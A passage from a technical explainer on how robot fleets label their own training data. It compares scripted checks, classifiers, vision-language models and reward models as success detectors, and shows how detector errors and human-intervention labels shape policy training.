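# Errors in automatic labels and success detection for robot fleet training data

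## How a robot fleet labels its own training data

A robot fleet is a group of robots that run the same control software and pool their recordings, so each robot's experience can improve all of them. Before a recording can serve as training data, it needs labels for whether the attempt worked, which task it shows, and which of its actions were good. People can label a few hundred recordings, but growing fleets produce more than people can label, so software does part of the labeling. An auto-labeler is any software that attaches a training label to a recording without a person deciding it. Auto-labelers make mistakes, and the next version of the control software is trained on the wrong labels too.

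A robot's policy is the model that controls it by turning sensor data, and usually an instruction such as "fold the shirt", into actions. Many recent fleets run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text.

### From deployment to retraining and back

An episode is one recorded attempt at a task, from start to end. In each round of training, the robots record episodes while running the current policy, and a person or an auto-labeler labels them. A central computer then retrains the policy on the labeled episodes, and the robots load the new policy and begin the next round.

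Rounds of data collection and training vary widely in length. At Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, worked in batches: four robots recorded 300 episodes of T-shirt folding, the team retrained the policy, and the robots recorded 300 more. The robot maker AGIBOT uses much shorter rounds. *SOP* (2026) describes a system in which ten two-armed robots upload each episode as it ends and typically receive new policy weights within seconds or tens of seconds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, measured the delays in a later AGIBOT system with 16 robots over an eight-hour run. The median episode became available for training 41 seconds after a robot produced it, which leaves little time to recheck a label before the policy trains on it.

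How long a wrong label stays in the training data also depends on the design. Amin and colleagues retrain each time on all the data collected for the task so far, so an episode mislabeled in the first round is still there in the third. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers fleets of up to 96 robots, keeps only a rolling window of recent successes, so old errors drop out with the old data.

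### What training does with a labeled episode

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded episodes, usually demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. It needs no outcome labels as long as every recording is worth copying. Some of a robot's own attempts are not, so filtered imitation uses only the episodes labeled as successes. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that gives an action a weight of one if the reward that followed it exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise.

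The 96-robot study also uses failed episodes to choose which successes to train on more often. Its software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of a failed episode, searches the stored successes for similar stretches, and trains more often on the closest matches (typically ten). The policy copies actions from the stored successes, so a failed episode mislabeled as a success would be stored and its actions copied. Mislabeling a success as a failure does less damage, because the policy loses a good example and spends extra training on a situation it already handled.

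Reinforcement learning trains a policy to increase a reward, a number that scores the robot's actions or their results. Offline reinforcement learning does this from a stored dataset, without new attempts by the robot during training. Both can learn from failures as well as successes, which matters when failures make up a large part of the data. Failures fill about a third of the 652.5 hours of stored recordings that Wang and colleagues started with. There is also some evidence that estimating future reward helps. Korniak and colleagues trained policies on many tasks at once and found that methods with a learned estimate of future reward improved performance on unseen tasks considerably more than filtered imitation did.

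### The labels, and the steps that use them

The outcome label records whether the episode achieved its task. Filtered imitation uses the label to choose training episodes, reinforcement learning turns it into reward, and the team uses it to compute the success rate that measures how well the whole effort is going.

An experiment by Amin and colleagues gives an idea of how much a one-bit success label can improve a policy. Their robots had to fold a T-shirt from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed, and an episode counted as a success only if the collar ended up centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 episodes each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The strict definition of success mattered a lot here because it marked otherwise good folds as failures when the collar was wrong. A labeler that could not make this distinction would have given the training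 no signal for correcting the fault.

An instruction label states an episode's task in words. A VLA learns what "put the juice in the cooler" means from episodes labeled with that sentence. Some policies also need labels for subtasks. The Physical Intelligence model, for example, writes out its next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then acts on that text. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated block-pushing dataset with 78,623 different instructions across 181,020 episodes.

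An episode's instruction and outcome depend on each other. In AGIBOT's grocery tasks, a robot succeeds only if it picks the item named in the instruction and places it correctly in time. In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the instructed action on a different object. Software that checked only whether something is on the shelf would count every such failure as a success.

An intervention is a person taking control from the policy, or stopping it, during an episode. The recording then contains a stretch of human action, and the three systems treat that stretch differently:

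- *SOP* gets its best results with HG-DAgger, a method in which a supervisor takes over when the robot is about to fail and the policy imitates the correction.
- Amin and colleagues mark every corrective action as good, whatever their other estimates indicate. They justify this by assuming that experts always correct well, though they also write that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.
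- Wang and colleagues store corrections like any other data and let the final outcome of the episode set the reward.

The remaining labels grade single moments. A value function is a model that predicts future reward from a given moment, and an action's advantage is how much better it turned out, or is predicted to turn out, than the value function predicted. The Physical Intelligence system gives the policy a short text with each action that marks its advantage as positive or negative. AGIBOT's later system uses its learned values to push the policy's actions in a better direction. Both systems derive these grades from outcome labels, so one wrong outcome label can distort the grades of many actions in the same episode, including actions that did not affect the outcome.

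### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

Robot fleets first labeled their own data on tasks that are easy to check, such as grasping, where fairly simple software can detect whether the gripper is holding something. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a grasping policy on over 580,000 real attempts and reached 96% success on unseen objects. They call the method self-supervised, meaning that the robots' own attempts generated the training signal and nobody had to label the grasps by hand.

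No single check works for many different tasks, so *MT-Opt* (2021) replaced the check with a success detector, which automatically labels whether an episode achieved its task. The detector was one neural network for all tasks, and it estimated the probability of success from the final image and the task's identifier. People without technical training produced its first examples of success through a purpose-built interface, and the team expected to add more data once the robots reached states where the detector was wrong.

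Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a model to predict how many time steps remain until the robot reaches its goal, and counted an episode as a success once the prediction fell below a very small threshold. The same predictions serve as a reward model, a learned model that scores an episode or a moment in it so that the robot can be trained to raise that score. An action scores well if it reduces the predicted number of remaining steps. On real robots pushing blocks around a board, software chose the instructions, assigned the rewards and detected the successes. One operator watched three or four stations and only had to reset a station when a block fell off or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for five minutes. After about 20 hours, the success rate rose from roughly 62–63% to 87–88%.

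The larger recent results mostly have people in this position.

| Work | What the robots did | What decides the outcome in training | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | Over 580,000 grasp attempts | An automatic signal from the robots' own attempts | Script |
| *MT-Opt* | Many manipulation tasks | A network that judges the final image, trained on examples people made | Model |
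| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Pushing blocks, and in one test a toy banana, on two to four real stations | A threshold on the predicted number of remaining steps | Model |
| Amin and colleagues | Laundry, espresso, cardboard boxes | Human labels | Person |
| *SOP* | Groceries, laundry, boxes, on 10 robots | Human interventions, or a reward specific to the task | Person or task-specific reward; no learned detector |
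| Wang and colleagues | Groceries, tea, juice, cocktails, shoes, on 16 robots | A success or failure label at the end of each episode | Not stated |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Five tasks, on up to 96 robots | An operator's yes or no | Person |

Several of the main results depend on human judgment of outcomes. Amin and colleagues list their reliance on human labeling as a limitation, and human raters also determined the success rates they report. The 96-robot study reports success rates of 93.3% to 99.2% across its tasks. As intended, it needed no further expert actions after the initial training, but operators still labeled every outcome. The highest success rates in *SOP*, between 0.94 and 0.98, come from the variant that imitates human corrections, and the paper names learned success detection as a direction for future work.

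Wang and colleagues report an average score of 0.95 over eight tasks, with trained human evaluators scoring the four long ones, but they do not state who or what assigns the outcome labels during training. For 80% of the stored hours, though, the label depends on where the data came from. Expert demonstrations count as successes, and "play" data, in which an operator deliberately explores ways to fail, counts as unsuccessful.

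The results are just as strong as evidence that fleets can improve from their own experience, but they are limited as evidence about automatic labels. A policy that improved with an operator's yes-or-no labels might not improve with a detector's. In the table, the real-robot evidence for using a model as judge comes from *MT-Opt* and from tasks that involve pushing objects around a board, where the result is easy to see.

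People have also kept this job for so long partly because labeling an outcome takes only a button press for someone who is already there to reset the scene. In the 96-robot study, the same operators did both. The case for an auto-labeler gets much stronger once resets no longer need a person at every station.

### A running example

Suppose a fleet collects 10,000 episodes in one round, and 60% of them succeed. The 16 robots in the run that Wang and colleagues profiled produced 1,604 episodes in eight hours, so at their pace the round would take about 50 hours. A success detector then labels every episode. It can mislabel a failed episode as a success, called a false success, or a successful episode as a failure, called a missed success.

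The detector has a sensitivity of 0.95, meaning that it labels 95% of true successes as successes. Its false-positive rate is 0.20, meaning that it labels 20% of true failures as successes. These values are invented for illustration and give the following counts.

| | Labeled success | Labeled failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Truly failed | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
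| Total | 6,500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |

The team sees only the bottom row, so it measures a success rate of 65%, five percentage points above the true rate. If it uses filtered imitation, it trains on the 6,500 episodes labeled as successes, and the robot failed in 800 of them. The false share, which is the share of episodes labeled as successes that were actually failures, is therefore 12.3%. The policy never trains on the 300 missed successes. Reinforcement learning uses all 10,000 episodes, so the 800 false successes are wrongly rewarded and the 300 missed successes are treated as failures.

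The false-positive rate measures how often the detector passes a failure, while the false share also depends on how many failures there are. If the same detector is used with a weaker policy that succeeds 30% of the time, 1,400 of the 7,000 failures pass and the false share rises to about 33%. With a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, it falls to 2.3%. A fleet learning a hard new task therefore trains on data with the highest false share when it has the fewest real successes to learn from.

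The error in the measured success rate also changes with the policy. The measured rate is 42.5% for the weak policy, which is too high, and 87.5% for the strong one, which is too low. It is exactly right when the true rate is 80%. These figures assume that the detector's two rates stay the same when the policy changes, which may well not be true.

### Random noise and systematic error

The counts say how many labels are wrong. They do not say which ones, and for training that can matter more.

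Suppose the 10,000 episodes are attempts to fold a shirt. In 1,000 of the 4,000 failures, the robot folded the shirt with the collar facing down. In the other 3,000, it dropped the shirt or left it half folded. The detector labels 800 of the 4,000 failures as successes.

With random label noise, the chance of an error may depend on whether the robot succeeded, but not on what else it did. Each failure has the same one-in-five chance of passing, so about 200 collar-down shirts and 600 other failures get a success label. The policy then trains on bad examples and learns more slowly or less well. But the noise doesn't reward one kind of failure more than another, and a properly folded shirt is still far more likely to get a success label than any kind of failure.

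Systematic label error is concentrated on particular behaviors, objects or scenes, so training can favor them. Suppose the detector usually misses collars that are left down. It passes 800 of the 1,000 collar-down shirts and rejects every dropped or half-folded one. The counts in the table above stay the same, with a false-positive rate of 0.20 and a false share of 12.3%. But a collar-down fold now gets a success label 80% of the time, close to the 95% for a correct fold. If collar-down folds are also quicker or easier, training may well shift the policy toward them.

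If the next policy folds 2,000 of the previously dropped or half-folded shirts collar-down, but folds no more shirts correctly than before, the measured success rate rises from 65% to 81% while the true rate stays at 60%. A team that watched only the measured rate would conclude that the round had gone very well.

Camera placement can cause errors of this kind. In a simulated task, Ghasemipour and colleagues had a two-armed robot push a peg into a socket, and success meant that the peg reached the very end. None of the four camera views showed whether it had. The simulator could check the success condition directly, so they added a small bonus to the reward whenever it was met. That check isn't available on a real robot, where a detector using the same four views would have trouble with every nearly inserted peg. A person at the bench could pick up the socket and look.

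## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

A team can label outcomes automatically with one of four kinds of success detector: a scripted check, a classifier trained for one task, a general VLM that answers yes or no, or a reward model trained on robot recordings. A script takes a few lines of code, while training a reward model takes thousands of labeled recordings. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of checking robot behavior, including human judgment, and found that the checks that take the fewest resources and the least time to use generally give the weakest evidence that the robot did the task.

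### Scripts and sensor checks

A scripted check reads measurements the robot already has, such as joint angles, gripper width and sometimes force. A programmer writes the condition for success, and the script outputs true or false. For example, fingers that stop before they touch each other after a grasp are probably holding something, so the programmer sets a threshold width below which the hand counts as empty. Some scripts also output how far the attempt was from the threshold. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that the gripper must close within 0.25 meters of the table. Closing at 0.1 meters satisfies the rule by 0.15 meters, and closing at 0.3 meters violates it by 0.05 meters.

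A script works well if its condition matches the task and its measurements are accurate. This is easy in a simulator, and Wan and colleagues list direct checks of the final state as available only in simulation. A real robot measures its own joints well but the objects around it much less accurately. Its scripts mostly test whether the arm moved as it should, so they fail to flag attempts in which the arm moved normally but the object ended up in the wrong place.

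Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, reproduced this problem in simulation with a two-armed robot that either passed a cube from one arm to the other or pushed a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly, varied their friction and ran a scripted controller, so some attempts failed for physical reasons. A simple check labeled attempts as successes using only joint data, while the simulator recorded the true outcome. Of the 500 attempts labeled successful in each task, 238 cube transfers (48%) and 159 peg insertions (32%) had actually failed. These rates depend on how much Bedi disturbed the objects and how lenient the check was, so they aren't estimates of how often a real fleet's scripts mislabel attempts.

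### A classifier for one task

A small classifier trained on labeled attempts at the same task can catch some of these false successes. It takes features the team picks and outputs a score, usually an estimated probability of success. Attempts that score above a chosen threshold, often 0.5, get a success label.

Bedi trained two classifiers for each task and tested them on 150 flagged attempts left out of training. One classifier used 39 statistics of the joints' velocities, and the other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels in the final camera image.

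| Task | What the classifier reads | False successes caught | True successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Cube transfer | Final image | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 93.8% | 99.0% |

A failed transfer shows up in the joint data because it changes the weight the arm carries, but a peg that stops short of the socket leaves a much weaker trace. If the test rates held for all 500 flagged insertions, the joint-data classifier would cut the share of false successes from 32% to about 17%, but would discard 63 of the 341 real successes. The image classifier would cut the share to about 3% and discard three or four real successes.

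Bedi treats the joint-data results as upper bounds. The simulator had no sensor noise, and during the first 100 steps of the transfer task the average feature differed between true and false successes by only about 0.001 in normalized units. Noise in a real robot's joint sensors would hide a difference that small. The insertion result also depends on the controller, which steered toward the peg's true position, so the arm's path changed whenever the peg moved. The study covers two tasks with a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the numbers would change on a rerun. The image results also need some caution because the classifier found the object by its color, which is easy in a clean rendered scene and harder on a cluttered table.

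The main drawback of these classifiers is that each new task needs new labels. Even the multi-task detector in *MT-Opt* needed human-made examples. A fleet that follows thousands of instructions needs a detector that takes the instruction as input.

### Asking a vision-language model

A general VLM takes as input the instruction, a set of video frames, and a question about whether the robot succeeded. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Software can take whichever of "yes" and "no" is more likely, or count the attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold.

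In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate videos of imagined robot attempts and needed a detector to select the successful ones for imitation. They used a VLM with four billion parameters that read 16 frames per attempt. It was not accurate enough without fine-tuning, so they fine-tuned it on success labels from their own robot's attempts. It still passed too many failures when they took its yes or no directly, so they accepted only attempts where the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. They compared the two methods on 40 attempts that they had labeled by hand. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

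| | Direct yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True successes kept | 15 | 10 |
| Missed successes | 7 | 12 |
| False successes | 8 | 2 |
| Failures caught | 10 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 68% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 44% | 11% |
| False share | 35% | 17% |

The threshold removed six false successes but also five true ones. With it, the detector rejected more than half of the real successes, and the team needed 1.5 times as many attempts to get the same number of good examples. This was practical for Guo and colleagues because they generated 500 imagined attempts per task in each round, compared with 50 real ones. On real robots, the same threshold would require 50% more robot time.

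The sample is also small. With two of 18 failures judged successful, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. In this sample, the model made mistakes in both directions at about the same rate, although Guo and colleagues describe its direct answers as overly optimistic. It answered "yes" for 23 attempts, and 22 attempts in total had succeeded.

### How accurate general models are

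*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is a broader test, with 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation. Of these attempts, 1,176 are failures and 1,021 are successes, and about three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Most earlier benchmarks came from a single project and produced failures on purpose, for example by pairing a good recording with the wrong instruction. A detector can score well on such a benchmark by recognizing signs of how the failures were produced. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the outcome labels from the original sources, inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand, and replaced any attempts whose labels were wrong or ambiguous.

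The evaluation covered 13 detectors: six general VLMs, two models trained for robot work in general, and five built to detect failures. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes labeled correctly and the share of failures labeled correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the 13 sources that contain both outcomes.

The invented detector in the running example has a balanced accuracy of 0.875, higher than anything in this comparison. A detector that correctly labeled 77% of successes and 77% of failures would pass 920 of the fleet's 4,000 failures and reject 1,380 of its 6,000 successes. About 17% of the attempts it passed would be failures.

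Accuracy also varied a lot between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one set of staged failures but only 0.60 on a set of contact-rich assembly tasks, where parts have to fit together. No other detector in the main comparison did better on assembly, and the average assembly score was 0.52, barely above guessing. In a rerun, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 0.61 on assembly, and 0.65 when everything except the relevant part of the image was blacked out.

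Navasardyan and colleagues think the kind of evidence needed explains this. The detectors do well when seeing which object moved where is enough, but badly when the outcome depends on contact, such as whether a peg is seated or the gripper is really holding something. That explanation fits the assembly scores, but it comes from looking through examples. The team did not label every attempt by the kind of evidence it required, so nobody has measured how much of the difference this explains.

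They also report that the models tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. In one failed attempt, a toy ended up at the mouth of a drawer, and the model's written reasoning raised but didn't answer the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it. In another, the gripper dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix this, since it averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

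The evidence that detectors generally report success too often is fairly weak, though. Most of the examples come from Gemma-4-31B, which the team inspected without a fixed procedure, and two of the purpose-built detectors make the opposite error, labeling almost every attempt a failure. Anyone using a detector would do better to measure the direction of its bias than to assume it.

Cropping the images improved accuracy slightly. The evidence that decides an outcome may cover only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction and had it draw a rectangle around the region that would settle the outcome. Software cropped the fixed camera views to that rectangle, and the same model then judged the attempt. Its mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 labels but made 160 correct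 ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on one simulated source and fell by four points or more on two real ones.

On assembly, cropping raised the score only from 0.567 to 0.591. A crop removes distractions, but it can't show contact that the camera did not capture. Four of the 14 sources also recorded force or sound, which *FailBench* does not use. A script or a small classifier could use those signals, which may give it an advantage over a VLM on contact-heavy tasks.

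### Reward models trained on robot data

A trained reward model usually starts as a general VLM and then learns from robot recordings with known outcomes or scores. It takes the video and the instruction as input and outputs a graded score.

*RoboReward* (2026) introduced two such models, with four and eight billion parameters, along with a training dataset and a benchmark of real-robot recordings with human-checked labels. The scores run from 1 to 5 and measure progress toward the goal. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes the training data as varied robot recordings combined with counterfactual instructions and temporal clips. A counterfactual instruction asks for something the robot did not do, so a good recording of "put the apple in the bowl" becomes a failed attempt at "put the pear in the bowl". A clip that ends early shows the task unfinished. Both methods turn successful recordings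 into failure examples with little effort, but they can't produce slipped grasps or dropped objects, because the original recordings contain none.

*Robometer* (2026) trains a model both to predict from single frames how far the task has progressed and to score the better of two recorded attempts higher. The comparison only requires knowing which attempt was better, so a failed attempt can help with training even if nobody can say whether it got 40% or 60% of the way.

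The failures in *Robometer*'s evaluation data come from both real and simulated policy runs. The simulator determined the outcome of the simulated runs. The real clips come from five robot setups at three universities and are labeled as success, partial progress or failure. Navasardyan and colleagues found no record that people had verified those labels, so they reviewed the clips by hand before using them.

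A graded score still needs a threshold for success, and researchers have set different ones. When Navasardyan and colleagues turned *RoboReward*'s human scores into outcomes, they counted only 5s as successes and excluded 4s as ambiguous. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, counted a model's scores of 4 and 5 as successes. For a fleet that folds shirts, the second rule could count nearly correct folds as successes, including those with the collar down.

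On its own benchmark, the larger *RoboReward* model had the best overall accuracy of 22 models. *RoboReward* also reports that more accurate scores on recordings led to better policies after reinforcement learning, in simulation and on real robots. In *FailBench*, however, Navasardyan and colleagues found that each of the five purpose-built detectors scored lower than the general model its developers had started from.

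| Purpose-built detector | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Two of these gaps are tiny. Guardian nearly tied its base model overall, but it scored far higher on the two sources from its own developers and lower on the average of the others (0.596 against 0.639). Specialized training seems to improve scores on familiar recordings and lower them elsewhere.

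A published accuracy score can mislead when most of the test set is failures. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set that was 79.7% failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On the balanced *FailBench* sample from the same source, the model labeled all 30 failures correctly but only two of the 30 successes.

Chen found a similar pattern with RoboJev-27B, an open detector released in October 2026. Chen fine-tuned a VLM with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 episodes. Other VLMs had labeled 10,216 of those, so the detector may have inherited mistakes that they share. It reads ten frames from the main camera, plus the final frame from any other cameras, and then scores the words "true" and "false" as answers. If those scores are z₁ and z₀, the probability of success is, apart from a negligible correction,

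p = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₀/T) + exp(z₁/T)).

Chen set the constant T to 0.9 using held-out data. T makes the probabilities more or less extreme, with the aim that about 80% of attempts with a score of 0.8 really succeeded. An attempt gets a success label if p is at least 0.5.

RoboJev-27B reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 held-out attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in the training data. Its base model reached 88.1% with the same images. On 459 attempts from labs and robots outside the robot-specific training, RoboJev-27B scored 78.2% and the base model 79.4%. The probabilities also became less reliable, as the average gap between predicted and actual success rates grew from 0.032 to 0.148. The predictions were often too low, so a threshold that works on one robot may reject many good attempts on another. Chen notes that the test sets could be inspected during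 development, so the results are not fully blind.

The *FailBench* panel included none of the newest general models, but Chen tested several. On the 459 unfamiliar attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol 79.1%, though they saw only four frames per attempt. Newer models have not clearly solved the problem of unfamiliar recordings. But scores depend heavily on which attempts are in the test. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 in *FailBench* on recordings from the same *Robometer* collection, after the *FailBench* team removed ambiguous clips, duplicate wrist-camera footage and a setup with a moving camera.

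In the same test, Robometer-4B scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure about 82% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was only 59.8% with the threshold at 0.5. A team that saw only the accuracy figure might discard a detector that needed a different threshold.

Some recordings are too unclear for any detector to judge reliably. Chen had one person label 200 attempts from public robot datasets, and that person couldn't judge 65 of them. RoboJev-27B was right about 93.3% of the other 135. A detector that can answer only success or failure has to guess on unclear videos, so a fleet needs a third option, such as sending them to a person or leaving them out of training.

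Chen estimates that running the detector costs about $0.19 in computing per 1,000 attempts, or roughly $2 for the 10,000 episodes in the running example, not counting video processing. Collecting trustworthy labels to train and check the detector is the expensive part.

### The same attempt in different words

A detector that reads instructions can also be sensitive to their wording. Jeung and colleagues tested this on 2,390 real-robot recordings with 21,673 paraphrased instructions, about nine per recording. The paraphrases used synonyms, changed the sentence structure, or switched between describing an action ("put the cup on the shelf") and describing its result ("the cup is on the shelf"). Three language models checked every paraphrase, and the team discarded it if any model found a change in meaning. In a sample of 210 paraphrases that people also judged, this check caught 24 of the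 25 that people had flagged.

The main measure was how often the same recording got a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action and result switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

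A single contradiction among about nine wordings is enough to count, so these rates are higher than the chance that any one paraphrase changes the label. For GPT-5.1, about 10% of the paraphrases in the last column reversed its label for the original instruction. Larger models were not reliably more stable. The *RoboReward* models did much better than the general ones, but they probably had an advantage because all the recordings came from *RoboReward*'s own benchmark. Jeung and colleagues also used the scores to choose the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average error, those with more frequent contradictions chose worse attempts.

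Using one fixed wording per task across a fleet would make the labels more consistent but not more correct. If the detector handles that wording poorly, it can make the same kind of mistake on every attempt at the task. Averaging each attempt's scores across several wordings would reduce this problem, and a person could review attempts whose scores conflict. At RoboJev-27B's estimated cost, scoring 10,000 episodes under nine wordings would take about $17 of computing. Chen did not test how sensitive RoboJev-27B is to wording.

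### Choosing a detector and a threshold

The choice of detector depends mainly on what evidence shows whether the attempt succeeded. If the robot can measure success directly, as with a simple grasp, a script is the cheapest option and may well be the most accurate. If a camera clearly shows where the objects ended up, a general VLM is a reasonable start, perhaps with cropped images. For contact-heavy assembly, no detector in *FailBench* is good enough to label attempts on its own, so the team needs a better view, a force sensor or a person.

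Labels from the fleet's own robots are probably more useful than a specialized detector from another lab. RoboJev-27B beat its base model by seven points on a robot from its training data but had no advantage on robots outside that data. A team also needs some hand-labeled attempts to set the success threshold, because the right one can differ between robots and tasks.

If the labels feed filtered imitation, the number to control is the false share, since the policy copies every attempt that passes. For a policy with true success rate s, and a detector with sensitivity r and false-positive rate f,

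false share = (1 − s)f / ((1 − s)f + sr).

A higher threshold lowers both r and f, and it helps as long as f falls by a larger proportion, as it did for Guo and colleagues. If their detector's rates held in the running example, where 60% of attempts succeed, the 0.8 threshold would cut the false share from 30% to 14%. For a weak policy that succeeds 30% of the time, the false share would still be 36%, down from 60%, and only 1,364 of the 3,000 real successes in 10,000 attempts would remain. In early rounds, it may make more sense to have people check the attempts that pass, about 2,100 in this case, than to raise the threshold further.

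A strict threshold can also change which successes the policy learns from. If the detector gives high scores mainly when the object is in full view, the threshold will tend to exclude attempts in cluttered scenes, even though the policy may need training data from those scenes. Comparing the mix of tasks and scenes before and after filtering would show whether this happens.

A missed success does more harm in reinforcement learning, which also trains on rejected attempts. On the 40 attempts that Guo and colleagues labeled, the 0.8 threshold mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, producing 14 wrong labels where the direct answers produced 15.

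If a success label earns a reward of 1 and a failure label earns 0, true successes earn r on average and true failures earn f. The difference, r − f, is the signal that separates good attempts from bad ones. In the same data, the stricter threshold raised this difference from 0.24 to 0.34, so reinforcement learning would probably benefit too, though less clearly than imitation. A sensible starting point is the threshold that maximizes r − f on hand-labeled attempts. Unlike the false share, r − f does not depend on how often the policy succeeds. This approach assumes that label errors are random, but a policy may learn to exploit systematic ones.

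Reinforcement learning can also use the probability as the reward, so an attempt with a score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6. This keeps information that a threshold throws away, but it relies on accurate probabilities, and RoboJev-27B's were much less accurate on unfamiliar robots. A more cautious option is to set two thresholds and leave out attempts that score between them. Chen did this with the labels from other VLMs, keeping only attempts whose average probability of success was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. With offline reinforcement learning, a fleet could do the same and store the uncertain attempts until someone has time to review them.

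## Reading human interventions as failure labels

When a person takes over from the policy, the recording shows when it happened and what the person did instead. The team gets this information without extra labeling, and it is more specific than an outcome label, which covers the whole episode. To train on it, though, the team has to make assumptions about the takeover, usually that the policy was failing just before, that the person's actions were good, and that whatever the person left alone was acceptable. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and training methods differ in which ones they rely on.

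### What each method does with a takeover

HG-DAgger's inventors tested it on simulated and real driving in 2019. The policy imitates the supervisor's corrections and never its own actions, so the method needs good corrections but doesn't label anything that came before them. As Wan and colleagues describe it, HG-DAgger also uses the states where people took over to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, so that the trained policy can flag similar states.

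Intervention-weighted regression, from 2020, imitates both the robot's actions and the person's but gives the person's more weight. It therefore still treats the robot's last actions before a takeover as examples to copy. Sirius, a 2023 system for robot manipulation, weights actions by how far the robot could be trusted at each point. It gives corrections more weight and the robot's actions just before a takeover little or none.

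In Sirius-Fleet, a model predicts failures from camera images and calls a person, who supplies the correction. As the policies improve, the system relaxes the thresholds for calling someone. A takeover in such a fleet partly depends on the prediction model, so it isn't an independent human label. The number of takeovers can also fall between rounds because the thresholds changed, even if the policy did not improve.

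RLIF gives the policy a negative reward when a person takes over and zero reward otherwise, so reinforcement learning favors behavior that doesn't lead to interventions. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions, because an action's value includes the discounted rewards that follow it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an action 15 steps before a takeover that is sure to happen carries about 86% of the penalty.

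HIL-SERL, published in 2025, stores the person's actions alongside demonstrations and the robot's own experience. Its reward depends only on task success, as it does for Wang and colleagues. Wan and colleagues report that HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success on precise tasks within a few hours. In these systems, a late or unnecessary takeover doesn't itself create a wrong label. But if a person rescues an episode and it then succeeds, the robot's earlier mistake also leads to a reward. Such episodes shouldn't count toward the policy's success rate.

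Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, reward the person's actions and leave the robot's earlier actions alone. Each step under human control earns a bonus b on top of the task reward. With ordinary value learning, the action that led to the takeover would inherit part of this bonus, and the policy could learn to get into trouble. They avoid this by training two estimates of the value of an action a in state s:

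Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_bonus(s, a) ← r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. The value of the next state comes from Q_task, which contains no bonus, so the bonus raises the value of only the person's own actions. The policy learns to prefer actions with a high Q_bonus and also imitates the corrections with a small weight. In simulation, success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single value estimate instead of two, success fell as the bonus grew.

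| Method | Robot's actions just before the takeover | Person's actions | Robot's other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used for imitation | Good | Not used for imitation |
| Intervention-weighted regression | Good | Good, with extra weight | Good |
| Sirius | Bad, so little or no weight | Good, with extra weight | Good |
| RLIF | Bad | Neutral | Neutral |
| HIL-SERL | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
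| *Q-OIL* | Neutral | Good | Neutral |

"Neutral" means that the takeover adds no label, although rewards later in the episode can still change an action's value.

### Was the policy failing just before?

Teegavarapu and colleagues also studied how people actually intervene. Eight people experienced in steering robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks over about 2,000 episodes. For each task, the team trained a reference policy and used its value estimates to judge how close the robot was to the goal at each step.

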